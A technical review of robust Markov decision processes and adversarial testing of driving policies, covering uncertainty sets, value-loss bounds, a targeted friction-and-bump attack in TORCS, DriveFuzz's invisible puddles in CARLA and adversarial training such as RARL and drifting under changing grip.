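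Recent work tries to keep the shared parameters without trying every combination. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (2026) describes the usual simplification as giving each appearance of a shared parameter its own name, so the adversary can vary each one separately. A tighter version keeps some of the links, but it requires solving an optimisation problem for every state and action in every round, so it is suitable only when there are few parameters.

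*Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) divides the parameter range into regions. It simplifies each region separately by finding the lowest and highest value of every transition probability and letting the adversary choose freely between them. For the van, a tester could divide the grip range into four regions, each 0.1 wide. The adversary could still combine a grip of 0.5 with one of 0.6, but no longer with one of 0.9. *Flexible Near Optimal Policies under Model Uncertainty* (2026) similarly covers the whole parameter range with cells and calculates bounds for each. Unlike a grid of single values, the cells leave no gaps, but their number also grows quickly with the number of parameters.

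Some linked sets have enough structure for an efficient calculation. In *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018), the transitions at all states are mixtures of the same r distributions, and the adversary chooses each distribution independently. Evaluating a policy then reduces to solving a decision process with r states. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) shows that the general hardness result does not apply to sets that limit the overall size of the change, measured by an Lp norm, and gives an efficient evaluation method for them. These sets allow links between states but do not tie the change to a physical quantity such as grip. No existing method is both exact and fast for a realistic driving test with many shared parameters.

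### An adversary who chooses once or at every step

Iyengar calls an adversary static if it keeps one transition function for the whole drive, as with the bend that is icy throughout, and dynamic if it can choose a new one at every step, as with the timed gust of wind.

Iyengar proved that the two adversaries are equally strong if the set is rectangular and the policy is memoryless. A memoryless policy behaves the same way each time it returns to a state, so the adversary's worst choice there stays the same. Nilim and El Ghaoui, in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, proved the same equality for drives of unlimited length. For the harder problem of finding the best policy over a limited number of steps N, they showed that the gap between the two adversaries shrinks in proportion to γ^N as N grows.

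The equality can fail badly if the states share a parameter. In an example from Grand-Clément, there are two states, and the policy earns 1 point whenever the state stays the same. The adversary can choose a transition function that always leads to the first state, one that always leads to the second, or a mixture of them. A dynamic adversary alternates between the two functions, so the state changes at every step and the policy earns nothing. A static adversary's best choice is a nearly even mixture, which keeps the state the same about half the time. With a γ of 0.99, the policy then earns about 50 of a possible 100 points.

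Grand-Clément also shows that the strength of a dynamic adversary depends on what it observes before it acts. If it sees the current state, it is exactly as strong against a memoryless policy as a static adversary that makes a separate choice for every state. Resetting the grip of the whole road at every step, after seeing where the car is, therefore has the same effect as giving each state its own grip. The van's 19% crash probability would be correct for such an attacker, but too high for a saboteur who can only choose the tyres before departure. If the adversary has to act before it sees the state, it can only estimate where the car is, and its problem becomes partially observable.

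The equality also fails for a policy with memory. Under a static attack, a recurrent network may be able to infer the grip from how the car responds to gentle braking, then slow down before the bend. A dynamic attack may change the grip before the car gets there. A tester who uses only a dynamic adversary may therefore underestimate how well a recurrent policy handles a road that is icy throughout.

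### How much value a small change can cost

A tester may want to know how bad things can get without calculating the worst dynamics. Suppose every next-state distribution changes by at most ε in L1 distance, and the reward depends only on the state and action and lies between 0 and Rmax. Let V be the policy's value under the original T, V' its value under the altered T', and Δ the largest difference between them at any state. Subtracting one Bellman equation from the other gives

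V(s) − V'(s) = γ Σ_a π(a|s) Σ_s' [T(s'|s,a) − T'(s'|s,a)] V(s') + γ Σ_a π(a|s) Σ_s' T'(s'|s,a) [V(s') − V'(s')]

The left-hand sum on the right of the equals sign is the loss from this step's altered probabilities. At most ε/2 of probability moves, and it can cost no more than the difference between the best and worst possible values, which is Rmax/(1 − γ). The remaining sum carries forward the differences from later steps and is at most γΔ. Therefore

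Δ ≤ γεRmax/(2(1 − γ)) + γΔ

and solving for Δ gives

Δ ≤ γεRmax/(2(1 − γ)²)

Researchers call this result the simulation lemma, because it also limits the error from evaluating a policy in an inaccurate simulator.

The square in the denominator makes the bound much larger for long drives. Roughly 1/(1 − γ) future steps count toward the policy's value, so counting ten times as many steps makes the bound about a hundred times larger. One factor of ten comes from rewards adding up over more steps, and the other from the altered dynamics affecting more steps.

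In the lane example, raising q from 1% to 2% lowers one outcome's probability by 0.01 and raises the other's by the same amount, so ε is 0.02. The value falls by 16.7 points, about a third, but the bound allows a fall of 99, almost twice the original value of 50.3. The bound overstates the loss for two reasons. First, it assumes that a car in its lane has 100 points to lose, when it has only 50.3. Correcting this alone lowers the result to 49.7. Second, it assumes that the loss recurs at every future step, even after the car has left the lane and has nothing more to lose. Correcting this too gives the exact loss of 16.7.

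Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, proved a better bound by tracking how much the two distributions over states still overlap after each step. At least a fraction 1 − ε/2 of the overlap survives each step, so the total error can never exceed the whole distribution. With unchanged rewards, their bound is

Δ ≤ Rmax [1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − ε/2))]

The table applies both bounds to the lane example, with different discount factors and ten steps per second.

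| γ | Time ahead, 1/(1 − γ) steps | Value at q = 1% | Value at q = 2% | Actual fall | Simulation lemma | Lobel and Parr |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 second | 9.17 | 8.47 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| 0.99 | 10 seconds | 50.3 | 33.6 | 16.7 | 99 | 49.7 |
| 0.999 | 100 seconds | 91.0 | 47.7 | 43.3 | 9,990 | 909 |

The simulation lemma is quite accurate for a policy that looks one second ahead. At 100 seconds, it allows a loss of 9,990 points, although no policy can earn more than 1,000. Lobel and Parr's bound never exceeds the possible total and is the tightest possible using only γ, ε and Rmax. It is exact for a car that never leaves its lane under the original dynamics. With a γ of 0.99, raising q from 0 to 1% reduces that car's total by 49.7 points, and the next percentage point reduces it by only 16.7. The same small change can therefore do the most damage to a policy that was previously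 very safe.

Very small probabilities matter on a long drive. A ten-minute drive has 6,000 steps. If the chance of leaving the lane is 1 in 100,000 per step, the car leaves it on 5.8% of drives. If an adversary doubles that chance, the car leaves the lane on 11.3% of drives, although ε is only 0.00002.

### Applying the theory to a neural driving policy

The robust Bellman equation depends on the policy only through π(a|s), the probability of each action in each state, so black-box access to a neural network is enough. The calculation also works with sensor noise if the policy is memoryless, because the tester can average the policy's action probabilities over the possible observations. The theory also justifies training an adversary by reinforcement learning, because the adversary faces an ordinary Markov decision process when the policy is fixed. However, a trained adversary may miss the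 worst case, so its failure to cause a crash does not prove that the policy is safe.

The exact calculation stores one value for every state, which is impractical for a car. Dividing its position along the road, sideways position, speed and heading into 100 intervals each gives 10^8 states, and adding the same four quantities for a lorry gives 10^16. *Robust Markov Decision Processes on Continuous State Spaces* (2026) instead evaluates the policy from samples, and the work this takes does not depend on the number of states. Halving the permitted error requires about four times as many samples. The method assumes a rectangular set made from mixtures of several transition functions that the tester can sample, such as a dry and an icy simulator. But an equal mixture of those two gives the car full grip on some time steps and almost none on others, rather than the medium grip of a damp road.

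Distances between probability distributions also suit driving simulators poorly, because many simulators are deterministic for a given state and action. If slightly lower grip moves the car's next position by a millimetre, the old and new distributions do not overlap. Their L1 distance is then 2, the maximum, and the bound on lost value is almost uninformative. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is infinite if the altered dynamics allow a next state that the original dynamics rule out, so for a deterministic simulator, any finite budget allows only the original dynamics.

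Kim and Sreenath (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty*, work around this by sampling from several simulators with different physical parameters. To get the worst distribution within a Kullback–Leibler budget, one multiplies the original probability of each next state s' by exp(−ηV(s')) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. This makes bad outcomes more likely, and a single number η determines by how much. They train a neural network to predict the right η instead of searching for it at every step. They also warn that testing a finite list of simulators can miss the worst case, which may lie between two simulators on the list.

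All these methods need a model of the dynamics, or at least samples from one. Ghosh, Atia and Wang (2025), in *Provably Near-Optimal Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning in Online Settings*, studied a learner that can gather experience only in the original environment, where the states that matter under the worst dynamics may never occur. A car that has driven only on dry asphalt, for example, has no data on how it moves in a slide. They proved that in the hardest cases, for one common type of uncertainty set, the data needed to find a nearly optimal robust policy grow with at least the fifth power of the number of steps per episode, so doubling the length of a drive requires at least 32 times as much data. Evaluating one fixed policy may need less data, but the states that matter may still go unvisited.

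Even a small budget can be too large for a useful test. An L1 budget of 0.02 lets the adversary move 1% of the probability at each step to any state, including one in which the car has hit a wall several kilometres away. Over 100 steps, that gives the same 63% chance of a crash for a careful policy, a reckless one or a parked car. Limiting the adversary to a range of grip values excludes such jumps, but it also links the dynamics of different states, so the tester has to give up either the fast exact calculation or some of the realism.

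## Searching for road conditions that make a trained policy fail

Driving has too many states to calculate the worst dynamics exactly, but a tester can still change a simulator's settings, run the policy and look at the result. In *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Pan, Xiao and colleagues attacked a neural driving policy this way by changing the road's friction and bumps. They chose the changes either by random guessing or with a second neural network that learned from its earlier attempts. The learned search got closer to the attacker's goal than random guessing did, but only by about 9% in the driving simulator, and the published figures do not show that the car failed in the way the attacker wanted.

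### A chosen state at a chosen time

The attack is targeted. The attacker picks a state s* in which the car should be after t steps, for example off the road and against an obstacle. The attacker then looks for a transition function T' under which the unchanged policy ends up as close to s* as possible:

T' = argmin_M ‖s* − E[s_t | π, M, s_0]‖

Here M ranges over the permitted transition functions, s_0 is the starting state, and E[s_t | π, M, s_0] is the average state at step t when policy π drives under M. The distance is L2, the square root of the summed squared differences between the components of the two states. Under this objective, a crash somewhere other than the target does not count as a success.

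The formula compares the target with the average state across runs, which can be misleading if the policy or the simulator is random. For example, if the car leaves the road on the left in half of the runs and on the right in the other half, the average state is in the middle of the road, where the car never ends up. This problem doesn't occur if both the policy and the simulator are deterministic.

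Fixing the time t also means that an attack can score poorly even when it causes the intended accident. At 20 m/s, a car that leaves the road at exactly the chosen point, but one second late, is still 20 metres from the target at step t.

The perturbation budget determines whether the attacker can reach the target. In the earlier braking example, the car stops after 25.5 metres on a normal road. An attacker who may change the grip by up to 10% can only move the stopping point to between 23.2 and 28.3 metres. If there is a stop line at 30 metres and the target is 5 metres past it, the best possible attack reduces the distance between the stopping point and the target by 30%, from 9.5 to 6.7 metres, but the car still stops before the line.

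### Random proposals and a learned attacker

Random search needs no training. The attacker repeatedly draws random values for the road parameters within the budget, lets the policy drive for t steps and measures how far the car ends up from s*. This works very well in the stop-line example because only one parameter, grip, matters. The lowest of twenty random grip values between 0.72 and 0.88 is about 0.728 on average, which brings the stopping point to within 0.3 metres of the best the attacker can do. With more parameters, good combinations become rare. If there are ten parameters and the right value of each lies in a particular half of its range, a random draw lands in all ten correct halves once in 1,024 attempts on average.

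The learned search uses DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), a reinforcement learning algorithm for continuous actions. DDPG trains two networks. One proposes an action, and the other estimates how much reward the action will bring. The first network then shifts its proposals in the direction that the second expects to pay better. In the appendix, Pan and colleagues give the attack as a loop:

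1. The attacker's network receives the current road parameters and outputs new ones.
2. The attacker changes the simulator accordingly. In the driving simulator, this means editing the XML files that define the road and recompiling them for every proposal.
3. The driving policy, which stays fixed, drives under the new conditions, and the attacker notes the state it reaches.
4. The attacker's network receives a reward of 1 divided by the distance between that state and the target.
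5. The attacker stores the old parameters, the new parameters and the reward, trains the network on the stored attempts, and starts again from the new parameters.

Each step the attacker takes therefore covers a whole drive. The road conditions stay the same throughout the drive, unlike in attacks that change the friction while the car is moving.

The reward in step 4 depends only on the new parameters, not the old ones, because the simulator starts a fresh drive each time. An ideal attacker would therefore output the same ten numbers whatever it received as input. The problem is an ordinary search for the best point in a ten-dimensional box, and reinforcement learning is one way to do it. Evolutionary algorithms and Bayesian optimisation are common choices when each trial takes a lot of computation, but Pan and colleagues compared DDPG only with random proposals.

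Both searches treat the policy as a black box, but the attacker still needs a working copy of it, its training environment, permission to alter that environment, and time for many complete drives. A developer has all of this, but someone who only watches the car on a public road does not.

### Results in TORCS and on two simulated robots

The driving experiments used TORCS, an open-source racing simulator. The policy was a deep Q-network, which estimates the future reward of each action and picks the action with the highest estimate. It chose among nine actions, such as "turn left and accelerate" or "decelerate", based on 84-by-84-pixel images. Without an attack, it drove for 1,351 steps and collected a reward of 1,720.8.

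The attacker controlled ten numbers that set the friction coefficient and the size of bumps on the road, and could change them by at most 10% of their original magnitude. Pan and colleagues mention that an attacker could also change the car's mass, but they did not vary it in TORCS. They also attacked two robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo, the one-legged Hopper and the two-legged HalfCheetah. The attacker changed the mass and inertia of the robots' body parts, again by at most 10%.

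The table gives the distance to the target state, so lower numbers are better for the attacker.

| Environment | Parameters changed | Random search | Learned search | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORCS (driving) | 10 | 25.02 | 22.75 | 9% |
| HalfCheetah | 32 | 7.91 | 5.76 | 27% |
| Hopper | 20 | 1.89 | 0.0017 | 99.9% |

Pan and colleagues conclude that the learned search performs better than random search, and in the appendix they call it very effective for targeted attacks. The Hopper result supports both claims. The distance of 0.0017 is more than a thousand times smaller than what random search achieved, so the robot almost certainly reached the chosen state. The TORCS results weakly support the claim that the learned search is better than random search, but not the claim that it is very effective. The learned search did better in all three environments, but if the two methods were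 equally good, this would still happen by chance one time in eight.

A difference of 2.27 means little unless we know how much each result varies between runs. DDPG starts from random network weights and explores at random, so two runs of the same attack can give different results. Pan and colleagues report one distance per method and environment, without the number of runs or a measure of spread. They gave both methods the same perturbation budget but do not state how many drives each was allowed, which matters because a random search improves by running longer. If the learned search tried 10,000 roads and the random search 100, a 9% advantage would be a poor result for the learned search.

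The scale of the distance is also unclear. If the state were the car's position in metres, the learned attack would have missed its target by 22.75 metres, about five car lengths, and clearly failed. But the policy's input is 84 × 84 pixels in 12 channels, or 84,672 numbers. If the state were this whole input, with each number scaled from 0 to 1, the largest possible distance would be 291. A distance of 22.75 would then correspond to a typical difference of about 8% of the brightness range per pixel, and 25.02 to about 9%. In that case the final image could look fairly similar to the target image, but this wouldn't show that the attack had reached its target, because different stretches of road can also look similar.

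The most useful missing number is how far from the target the car ends up without an attack. Both searches worked well if that distance is normally 200 units, but if it is normally 26, they had little effect and the car may simply have driven on. As in the stop-line example, the distance can shrink without anything dangerous happening.

Pan and colleagues say the target state is the last state of a drive under "abnormal dynamics", so at least one transition function leads the policy there. They do not give the values that define these dynamics. If the values lie within the 10% budget, an attack could have reached the target exactly, and both searches missed it by more than 20 units. Otherwise, it is unknown how close any attack could have come.

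The only other evidence is the published image sequences, which show the car's drive under normal dynamics, under the abnormal dynamics and under each of the two attacks. Pan and colleagues judge by eye, from a single sequence for each case, that the last images from the learned attack resemble the target. They give no crash rate, rate of leaving the road or driving reward for the dynamics attack.

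Pan and colleagues made such a comparison for the observation attacks in the same paper. Without an attack, the policy's reward over 500 frames was 571.4. A white-box attack that changed each pixel by at most 5% of its range reduced the reward to 5.8, while random noise of the same strength left it between 582 and 604. The drop under attack is far larger than any plausible variation, so the TORCS policy was very sensitive to false images. The paper gives no equivalent figures for the dynamics attack, so the policy's sensitivity to friction and bumps remains unmeasured.

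### Why the driving result may be weaker

The number of parameters does not explain the pattern in the table. Random search should work least well when there are many parameters, so the learned search should have its biggest advantage on HalfCheetah, which has 32. But its advantage was much bigger on Hopper, which has 20.

The attacker's reward is a more likely reason. It is 1 divided by the distance to the target, so it barely changes while the car is far away. Getting one unit closer raises the reward from 0.040 to 0.042 if the distance was 25, but from 0.5 to 1 if the distance was 2. On Hopper, random proposals already came within 1.89 of the target, so the learner could find large differences in reward early. In TORCS, it had to distinguish rewards of about 0.040 and 0.044. A reward equal to the negative distance would have risen by the same amount for each unit closer, but Pan and colleagues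 did not test one.

The budget may also have been too small for a car. Maximum cornering speed is proportional to the square root of grip, so 10% less grip lowers it by only 5%. On dry asphalt, the limit in the 100-metre bend falls from 29.7 to 28.2 m/s, which leaves a wide margin for a policy that takes it at 20 m/s. Friction changes of this size can push a car off the road only if it already drives close to the limit, as it might in a racing simulator. Bumps could add to the effect, for example by briefly reducing the load on a tyre, but the results do not separate bumps from friction.

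A tester with the same simulator could settle much of this with only 1,025 drives, one under the original dynamics and one under each of the 1,024 combinations of the ten parameters' highest and lowest values. Comparing the drives would show how far a 10% change can move the car. The worst case can lie between the extremes, so this would not replace a search, but it would provide a baseline for judging the search's results.

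### What the published version changed

The paper first appeared as a 2019 preprint, with Xiao as first author, and described its method as the first targeted attack on environment dynamics. Pan and colleagues dropped this claim from the version for AAMAS, a conference on autonomous agents, along with an attack that altered the policy's actions directly. The three pairs of distances stayed the same, so the later version added no new evidence for the dynamics attack.

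In the published version, Pan and colleagues instead claim to be the first to apply adversarial attacks to physical robots controlled by deep reinforcement learning. Their evidence comes from an Anki Vector, a small toy robot that had learned to move around a closed playground without hitting the walls. They printed an image patch and placed it in the robot's view at five positions, testing 50 viewing angles from −60 to 60 degrees. The black-box patch produced the chosen wrong action in 50% of cases when it was directly in front of the robot, and in 29% to 38% of cases at the other positions. This experiment attacked the robot's observations, so it provides no evidence about whether the road attack would work outside a simulator.

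In the discussion, Pan and colleagues nevertheless describe the dynamics attack as potentially the more realistic risk, because an attacker can change a road without access to the car's software. This is reasonable for making the change, but finding the right change still requires a copy of the policy and a simulator. They also say that the agent in their experiments tends to fail when road conditions change, which is a stronger claim than the TORCS figures support.

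### How a survey classifies the attack

Readers looking for dynamics attacks in the survey literature could easily miss this one. Demontis and colleagues list the 2019 version three times in their table of attacks on single agents, as a change to observations, to actions and to the environment. The last entry is accurate and gives the attacker's goal as making the environment reach a target state.

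In the survey's separate table of attacks on driving, however, the paper by Pan and colleagues has only one entry. It lists the attacker's action as painting a pattern on the street and the goal as suboptimal behaviour. It omits friction and bumps. No experiment in the published paper involves a painted street. In TORCS, Pan and colleagues changed either the pixels of the images or the properties of the road. The survey's accompanying text refers to "printed perturbations", which fits the patch in front of the toy robot better than anything in the driving simulator.

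The survey's categories make this kind of mix-up easy. Demontis and colleagues use a single code for every attack that changes the environment, whether the attacker sticks a printed patch on an object, paints lines on a road or lowers the road's friction. Of these, only lowering the friction changes the dynamics.

The misclassification also affects one of the survey's conclusions. Demontis and colleagues name only two attacks on driving that an attacker could carry out in the real world, and this paper's is one of them. They base that judgement on the printed perturbations and do not assess whether anyone could change a real road's friction as the attack requires. The survey is also inconsistent about a 2020 attack by Jianwen Sun and colleagues. The text describes it as altering the environment's response to the agent, but the table of multi-agent attacks lists it as a change to observations.

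### Fuzzing with invisible puddles

*DriveFuzz* (Kim, Jeon and colleagues, 2022) varied the road surface in CARLA as part of a broader search for faults in complete driving systems. It used fuzzing, a software testing method in which a program generates many varied inputs and keeps modifying the most promising ones. Each input is a driving scenario with a map, a start and destination, other vehicles and pedestrians, weather, and puddles.

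A puddle in DriveFuzz is an area of low friction with a random position, size and friction value. It is invisible, like black ice, so it changes how the car responds without changing the camera image. DriveFuzz also adjusts eight weather settings, including a separate one called "puddle". Kim and colleagues treat the weather as affecting only sensing and perception, and the invisible puddles as affecting planning and the execution of commands. A scenario that adds only an invisible puddle is therefore a pure dynamics attack.

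DriveFuzz starts from a drive that the system completes without trouble in sunny weather, with no other road users or puddles. It adds one element, such as a puddle, and produces several variants by changing that element's properties. It simulates each variant and stops if the car collides, breaks a traffic rule or stands still without reason for more than 60 seconds. If no variant causes a failure, DriveFuzz keeps the one with the worst driving, adds another element and repeats the process. After a set number of rounds without a failure, it moves on to a new starting drive.

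To compare drives without a failure, DriveFuzz calculates a score:

score = −(hard accelerations + hard brakings + hard turns + oversteers + understeers + c/d)

Oversteer means the rear tyres lose grip and the car turns more than the driver intended, and understeer means the front tyres lose grip and it turns less. The last term contains the smallest distance d to another road user and a constant c that sets its weight. The other terms count the simulation frames in which each event occurs, so longer slides lower the score more. The score therefore gives the search a graded signal of danger before anything has gone wrong. The TORCS attacker lacked this signal because its reward measured only the car's final position.

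A slippery surface affects the components of the score differently. DriveFuzz counts braking or acceleration as hard from 0.6 g. On a flat surface with a friction coefficient below 0.6, the tyres cannot produce that much force, so a car can slide through a puddle with its brakes fully on and record no hard braking. The search has to detect such puddles from oversteer and understeer, or from what happens when the car gets back onto dry road.

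Kim and colleagues tested the slide detection in two staged drives. In one, a car entered a puddle while turning left at an intersection. Within 28 frames it was sliding to the right despite steering left, and it came out of the puddle just before it would have mounted the pavement. The detector reported understeer in three frames of this drive.

### What the puddles revealed

The tests covered two driving systems, neither of which is a policy trained by reinforcement learning. Autoware is a full open-source system that several manufacturers use, and Behavior Agent is a simpler one that comes with CARLA. Behavior Agent plans a route and follows it with a PID controller, a standard method for correcting the difference between desired and actual speed.

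From 40 starting drives, DriveFuzz found 33 previously unknown faults: 17 in Autoware, 13 in Behavior Agent and 3 in CARLA itself. Only two of them appear exclusively under the strategy that adds nothing but puddles. Both are in Behavior Agent, and both led to collisions and to the car leaving its lane:

- When the car slides past points on its planned route, the planner does not calculate a new route. The car then attempts impossible manoeuvres to get back to the points it missed.
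- When the wheels spin on a puddle, the car stays below its target speed, so the controller keeps increasing the torque. As soon as the tyres reach dry road, the car shoots forward and goes out of control.

The commands that spin the wheels would be harmless on a surface with normal grip. The controller receives the correct speed and responds as designed, but without that grip, more torque no longer produces more speed. Kim and colleagues point out that Behavior Agent lacks electronic stability control, a common feature of real cars that brakes individual wheels and limits engine power during a slide. Some real vehicles might therefore prevent this failure even with the same driving software. A neural policy that has learned to accelerate whenever the car is slow could make the same mistake, but Kim and colleagues did not test one.

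These results are easier to interpret than the TORCS distances because every starting drive was safe before DriveFuzz changed it, which provides the baseline that the TORCS results lack. Kim and colleagues also traced each failure to a particular part of the software by replaying the recorded data. This helps to exclude cases in which the puddle was so slippery that any driver would have crashed. However, they do not report the friction values at which the two faults occurred, so a developer cannot tell whether a wet road would be enough to cause them or only ice.

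The score's benefit is less certain for puddles than for traffic. In a six-hour test on Autoware, repeated three times, DriveFuzz found an average of 19 failures with the score and 10 without it. All the failures found with the score came from three faults in avoiding collisions with other road users. Kim and colleagues did not run the same comparison for puddles alone, so they do not show that the score finds dangerous friction values faster than random choice. Pan and colleagues also leave open how much a guided search gains when only the road surface changes.

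They do show that a search guided by the wrong score can miss such failures entirely. AV-Fuzzer, an earlier testing tool, gives higher scores to scenarios that bring the car closer to other vehicles. Its score would not guide the search toward the puddle that makes the wheels spin, because no other vehicle is involved.

Simulation time limits both kinds of search. A drive in DriveFuzz took 150 seconds on average, 94% of which was spent on simulation. At that rate, the four parallel simulators that Kim and colleagues used can run about 16,000 drives in a week, which is enough to search a few road parameters but not every combination of friction, bumps, weather and traffic.

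DriveFuzz only sets up the scenario and measures how the car moves, so it needs neither the driving system's source code nor knowledge of how the system works. A developer could therefore replace Behavior Agent with a trained neural policy and search for puddles that make it fail. The two studies did not test this combination. Pan and colleagues attacked a trained policy with small changes to a racing track, while Kim and colleagues tested conventional driving software on much more varied roads. Neither study covers a 2025- or 2026-level end-to-end driving model, in which one neural network turns camera images directly into driving commands or a planned path.

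## Changing friction, forces or actions while the car drives, and training against it

The searches in TORCS and CARLA set the road surface before the car started driving. An adversary that acts during the drive can wait until the car is already in a bend before taking away its grip. This adversary is usually a second neural network, also trained by reinforcement learning. Most researchers who build one want to make a driving policy more robust, so they also train the policy against the adversary and then test whether it handles changed dynamics better.

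### Where an adversary can intervene within one time step

Schott and colleagues list four ways an adversary can interfere within a single time step, besides falsifying the observation. In the formulas below, Ψ gives the probability of each change the adversary can make, and T^ξ is the resulting transition function that the policy acts under.

- Changing the action: T^ξ(s'|s,a) = Σ_b Ψ(b|s,a) T(s'|s,b). The policy commands a steering angle a, but the wheels turn to b.
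- Changing the state before the transition: T^ξ(s'|s,a) = Σ_u Ψ(u|s,a) T(s'|u,a). The policy decides to change lanes because it has observed a gap. Before the car moves, the adversary shifts another vehicle into the gap, so the car carries out its decision in a different state u.
- Changing the transition itself: T^ξ(s'|s,a) = T_Ψ(s'|s,a). The adversary replaces T with other rules for this step, for example by lowering the grip.
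- Changing the next state: T^ξ(s'|s,a) = Σ_u T(u|s,a) Ψ(s'|u). The lane change goes normally and leads to u, but the adversary then moves a neighbouring vehicle before the policy receives its next observation.

All four formulas give the probability of reaching s' after the policy chooses a in state s, and this probability differs from T(s'|s,a). The policy never observes b or u, so a single step doesn't reveal which kind of interference took place. If the adversary follows a fixed rule that depends only on the current state and action, its interference is equivalent to changing the transition function.

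Changing the action is the most limited intervention, because the next-state probabilities are still a mixture of those that the car's own actions allow. The same is true of an observation attack, but here the adversary does not have to find a false image that provokes the action it wants. Changing the action is also the easiest intervention to program, because the tester only has to alter a few numbers that the policy sends to the simulator, while the other interventions require access to the simulator's state or code.

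Moving a vehicle before the transition can lead to much the same traffic situation as moving it afterwards, but in the first case the policy has acted on an outdated observation and can only react one decision later. A car that travels at 20 m/s and makes ten decisions a second covers 2 metres in that time. That distance could be the whole safety margin in a tight lane change, though it hardly matters on an open road.

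### Training a policy and its adversary in turn

The best-known way to train against such an adversary is robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL). In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) built on control engineers' long-standing practice of treating errors in a model as extra forces on the system. Unexpectedly high friction, for example, acts like an extra force against the direction of motion wherever two surfaces touch. In RARL, a neural network learns to choose these forces.

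At each step, the protagonist μ and the adversary ν both observe the state. The protagonist chooses an action a and the adversary a force f. The protagonist receives the reward r and the adversary receives −r, so training looks for

max_μ min_ν E[Σ_t r(s_t, a_t, f_t)]

RARL first updates the protagonist several times with the adversary fixed, then updates the adversary with the protagonist fixed, and repeats. While the protagonist is fixed, the adversary faces an ordinary decision process, as in the robust Bellman equation. The perturbation budget is the maximum force the adversary can apply. With a budget of zero, RARL is the same as ordinary training, but if the budget is too large, the adversary can always prevent the protagonist from succeeding.

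Pinto and colleagues tested RARL on five simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum and moving a swimmer, a hopper, and two running robots, HalfCheetah and the two-legged Walker2d. For each task, they trained 50 policies from different random starting points and compared them with policies from ordinary training. With no disturbance, the best RARL policy scored higher on HalfCheetah (5,444 against 5,093) and Walker2d (5,854 against 5,418), about 1% lower on the swimmer and hopper, and the same on the pendulum.

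The RARL policies also kept more of their reward when the researchers changed the robots' mass or the friction after training, even though the adversary had only pushed the robots during training. On Hopper, however, the adversary had learned to counteract gravity while the foot was on the ground, which reduces friction. Pinto and colleagues also suggest giving the adversary "super-powers", such as suddenly changing the friction coefficient, but their experiments used only forces.

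Later researchers found the training less stable than these results suggest. *Taming the Adversary* (2026) describes how the adversary can learn faster than the protagonist, which makes its disturbances too aggressive and training unstable. Newer methods still often use the same kinds of simulated robot. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026), for example, covers four MuJoCo tasks, none of which involve driving. The researchers train a new adversary against each finished policy, which is a stricter test than replaying old disturbances.

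*Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2019) applied RARL to driving. The simulated car starts at 10 m/s on an empty, straight, three-lane road and has to keep or change lanes. The adversary disturbs the acceleration by up to 0.6 m/s² and the steering angle by up to 4 degrees, each 20% of its maximum. The lanes are 3 metres wide, and an uncorrected steering error of 4 degrees moves the car more than a metre sideways within a second.

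Training went wrong in three ways. Some protagonists became too cautious, and some failed so often early on that they never learned to drive well. The adversary also tended to disturb the car at full strength all the time, so the protagonist learned to handle maximum disturbances but coped badly with others.

Ma and colleagues therefore gave the adversary an extra reward for keeping its disturbances below the maximum. Early in training, the protagonist fails whatever the adversary does, so weak disturbances earn the adversary the most reward. Stronger ones become worthwhile only as the protagonist improves. Ma and colleagues report that the resulting policy drove more efficiently and had fewer collisions than one from ordinary training. The road was empty, so a "collision" here means that the car left the road.

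### Friction that changes during a drift

*Autonomous Vehicle Drifting Under Dynamically Changing Road Friction Using Adversarial Agents* (2025), by researchers in Budapest, gives an adversary direct control of the road's grip while a simulated rear-wheel-drive car tries to drift in a circle. In a drift, the car's tyres slide and it points well away from its direction of travel, so its movement depends heavily on grip.

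The car starts each ten-second episode driving straight ahead at 8 m/s. It should reach a forward speed of 10 m/s on a circle with a radius of 12.5 metres, while pointing 20 degrees away from its direction of travel. The policy controls only the accelerator and the steering wheel, updating both every 0.01 seconds. It receives six numbers: the car's forward and sideways speed, its turning rate, and how quickly each is changing. The policy does not receive the grip as an input, but can in principle infer something about the grip from how the car responds.

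The adversary receives the same six numbers, and its reward is the negative of the policy's. Every 0.1 seconds it sets the friction coefficient to any value between 0.35 (roughly a snow-covered road) and 1.05 (dry asphalt). The researchers chose this interval because their original policy could ignore sudden changes that came more often.

They trained the policies and adversaries in this order:

1. They trained the original policy on roads whose grip stayed constant during an episode but varied from one episode to the next, over the same range from 0.35 to 1.05.
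2. They trained an adversary against this policy, then trained the policy further against that adversary.
3. They repeated this process until they had ten adversaries. The stopping rule was to end the sequence once a new adversary no longer reduced the policy's reward compared with the previous round.
4. They took the latest policy and trained it against all ten adversaries together.

The original policy had trained with ordinary domain randomisation across every permitted grip value, but it still performed poorly against the adversaries. In one test, the grip fell from 0.75 to 0.35 just as the car was starting to drift, stayed there for a while and then returned to 0.75. The car spun out under the original policy. Since the policy had trained on both values separately, the failure came from the change during the manoeuvre. The first adversary had exposed this weakness, and a patch of snow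 could easily cause a similar change in grip on a real road.

The collectively trained policy started the drift and kept it stable in the same test. It also handled all ten adversaries well. The last policy trained against a single adversary did worse than the original one, because it had overfitted to the tenth adversary and largely forgotten how to deal with the others. Training against one adversary at a time can therefore make a policy worse overall, even if it improves against its current opponent. The researchers note that forgetting may also waste effort, because a later adversary can succeed by repeating what an earlier one did. They suggest training each new policy on all previous adversaries.

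The study makes a good case for collective training but does not show how far the robustness extends. The researchers tested the collectively trained policy only against the ten adversaries it had trained against, in one run each, and against a drop in grip that the first of them had found. A better test would be to train an eleventh adversary against the finished policy, as in the recent work on simulated robots. The researchers also did not compare the policies on roads with constant grip, so any loss in ordinary performance is unknown.

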